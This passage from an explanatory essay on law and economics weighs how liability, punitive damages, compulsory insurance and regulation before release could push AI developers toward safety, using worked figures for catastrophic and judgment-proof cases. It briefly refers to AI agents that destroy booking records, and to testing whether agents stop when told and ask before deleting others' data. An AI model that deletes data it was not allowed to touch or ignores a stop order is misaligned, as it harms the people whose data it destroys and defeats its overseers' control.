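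His argument is weaker for the travel company's agent. Most of the benefit of correcting a booking goes to the company and its customers, who can pay for it. If the agent is not worth using once its price includes the cost of the records it destroys, the supplier has been subsidising it.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) describe a more general trade-off in which a larger share of liability can lead a manufacturer to invest more but may slow the spread of AI. Slower spread is harmful where an AI system would make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, as the agent in the hospital example did.

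### Losses that no developer could pay

A developer can also be too poor to pay if the loss is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines one with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost under strict liability | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
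| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The costs and probabilities are his, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Because a strictly liable developer can lose no more than $5 billion, it chooses the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one is best for society as a whole.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence here, for a reason Shavell gave in 1986. Enough care removes liability entirely under negligence, but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million cost of the basic programme. That comparison also gives the developer's lawyers an argument for safety that managers will understand.

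The advantage disappears if the court requires the comprehensive programme. Complying would cost the developer $200 million, so it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps only when reasonable care is cheap compared with what the developer has to lose. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* questions Shavell's result more broadly, finding that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money, as training and testing do.

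A developer that has already caused a ruinous loss may become more dangerous. Ramakrishnan fears that, because it has little left to lose, it might take bigger risks while the case is in court in the hope of earning enough to survive. An AI company, for example, could release a more powerful model sooner.

Punitive damages could make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Weil has proposed awarding them when a model causes a harm that could have been far worse. Suppose a fault causes five $1 million losses a year and also carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $20 million a year, so a court could add $4 million to each of the five awards. But juries would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute, and the larger awards would give developers more reason to hide small incidents. American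 courts also usually award punitive damages only for reckless or malicious conduct.

Compulsory insurance works best for ordinary losses like the supplier's. Economists, including Shavell (2005), have long studied it and minimum asset requirements as remedies for judgment-proof companies. If the law required each travel company to insure against a $1 million loss, a fair premium would be $20,000 a year for the ordinary agent without supervision and $5,000 for the controllable one. Small deployers would then pay $14,000 more for the controllable agent, just as wealthy ones would. If insurers could not tell the agents apart and charged the same for both, deployers would pay nothing more for the controllable one. Insurance would still compensate victims, but the developer would have no reason to invest in control. Insurers would therefore need developers' test results to set different premiums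 for the two agents.

No insurer could cover a $200 billion loss alone, so for catastrophes the main alternative is regulation before release. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why neither regulation nor liability is enough alone. Regulators know too little about each risk to set the right precautions, and companies that escape a lawsuit or cannot pay have too little reason to take them. Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. A regulator could test before release whether an agent stops when told to and asks before deleting other people's data. These tests would miss failures nobody had thought to test for, so the developer would need some other reason to keep looking for them.
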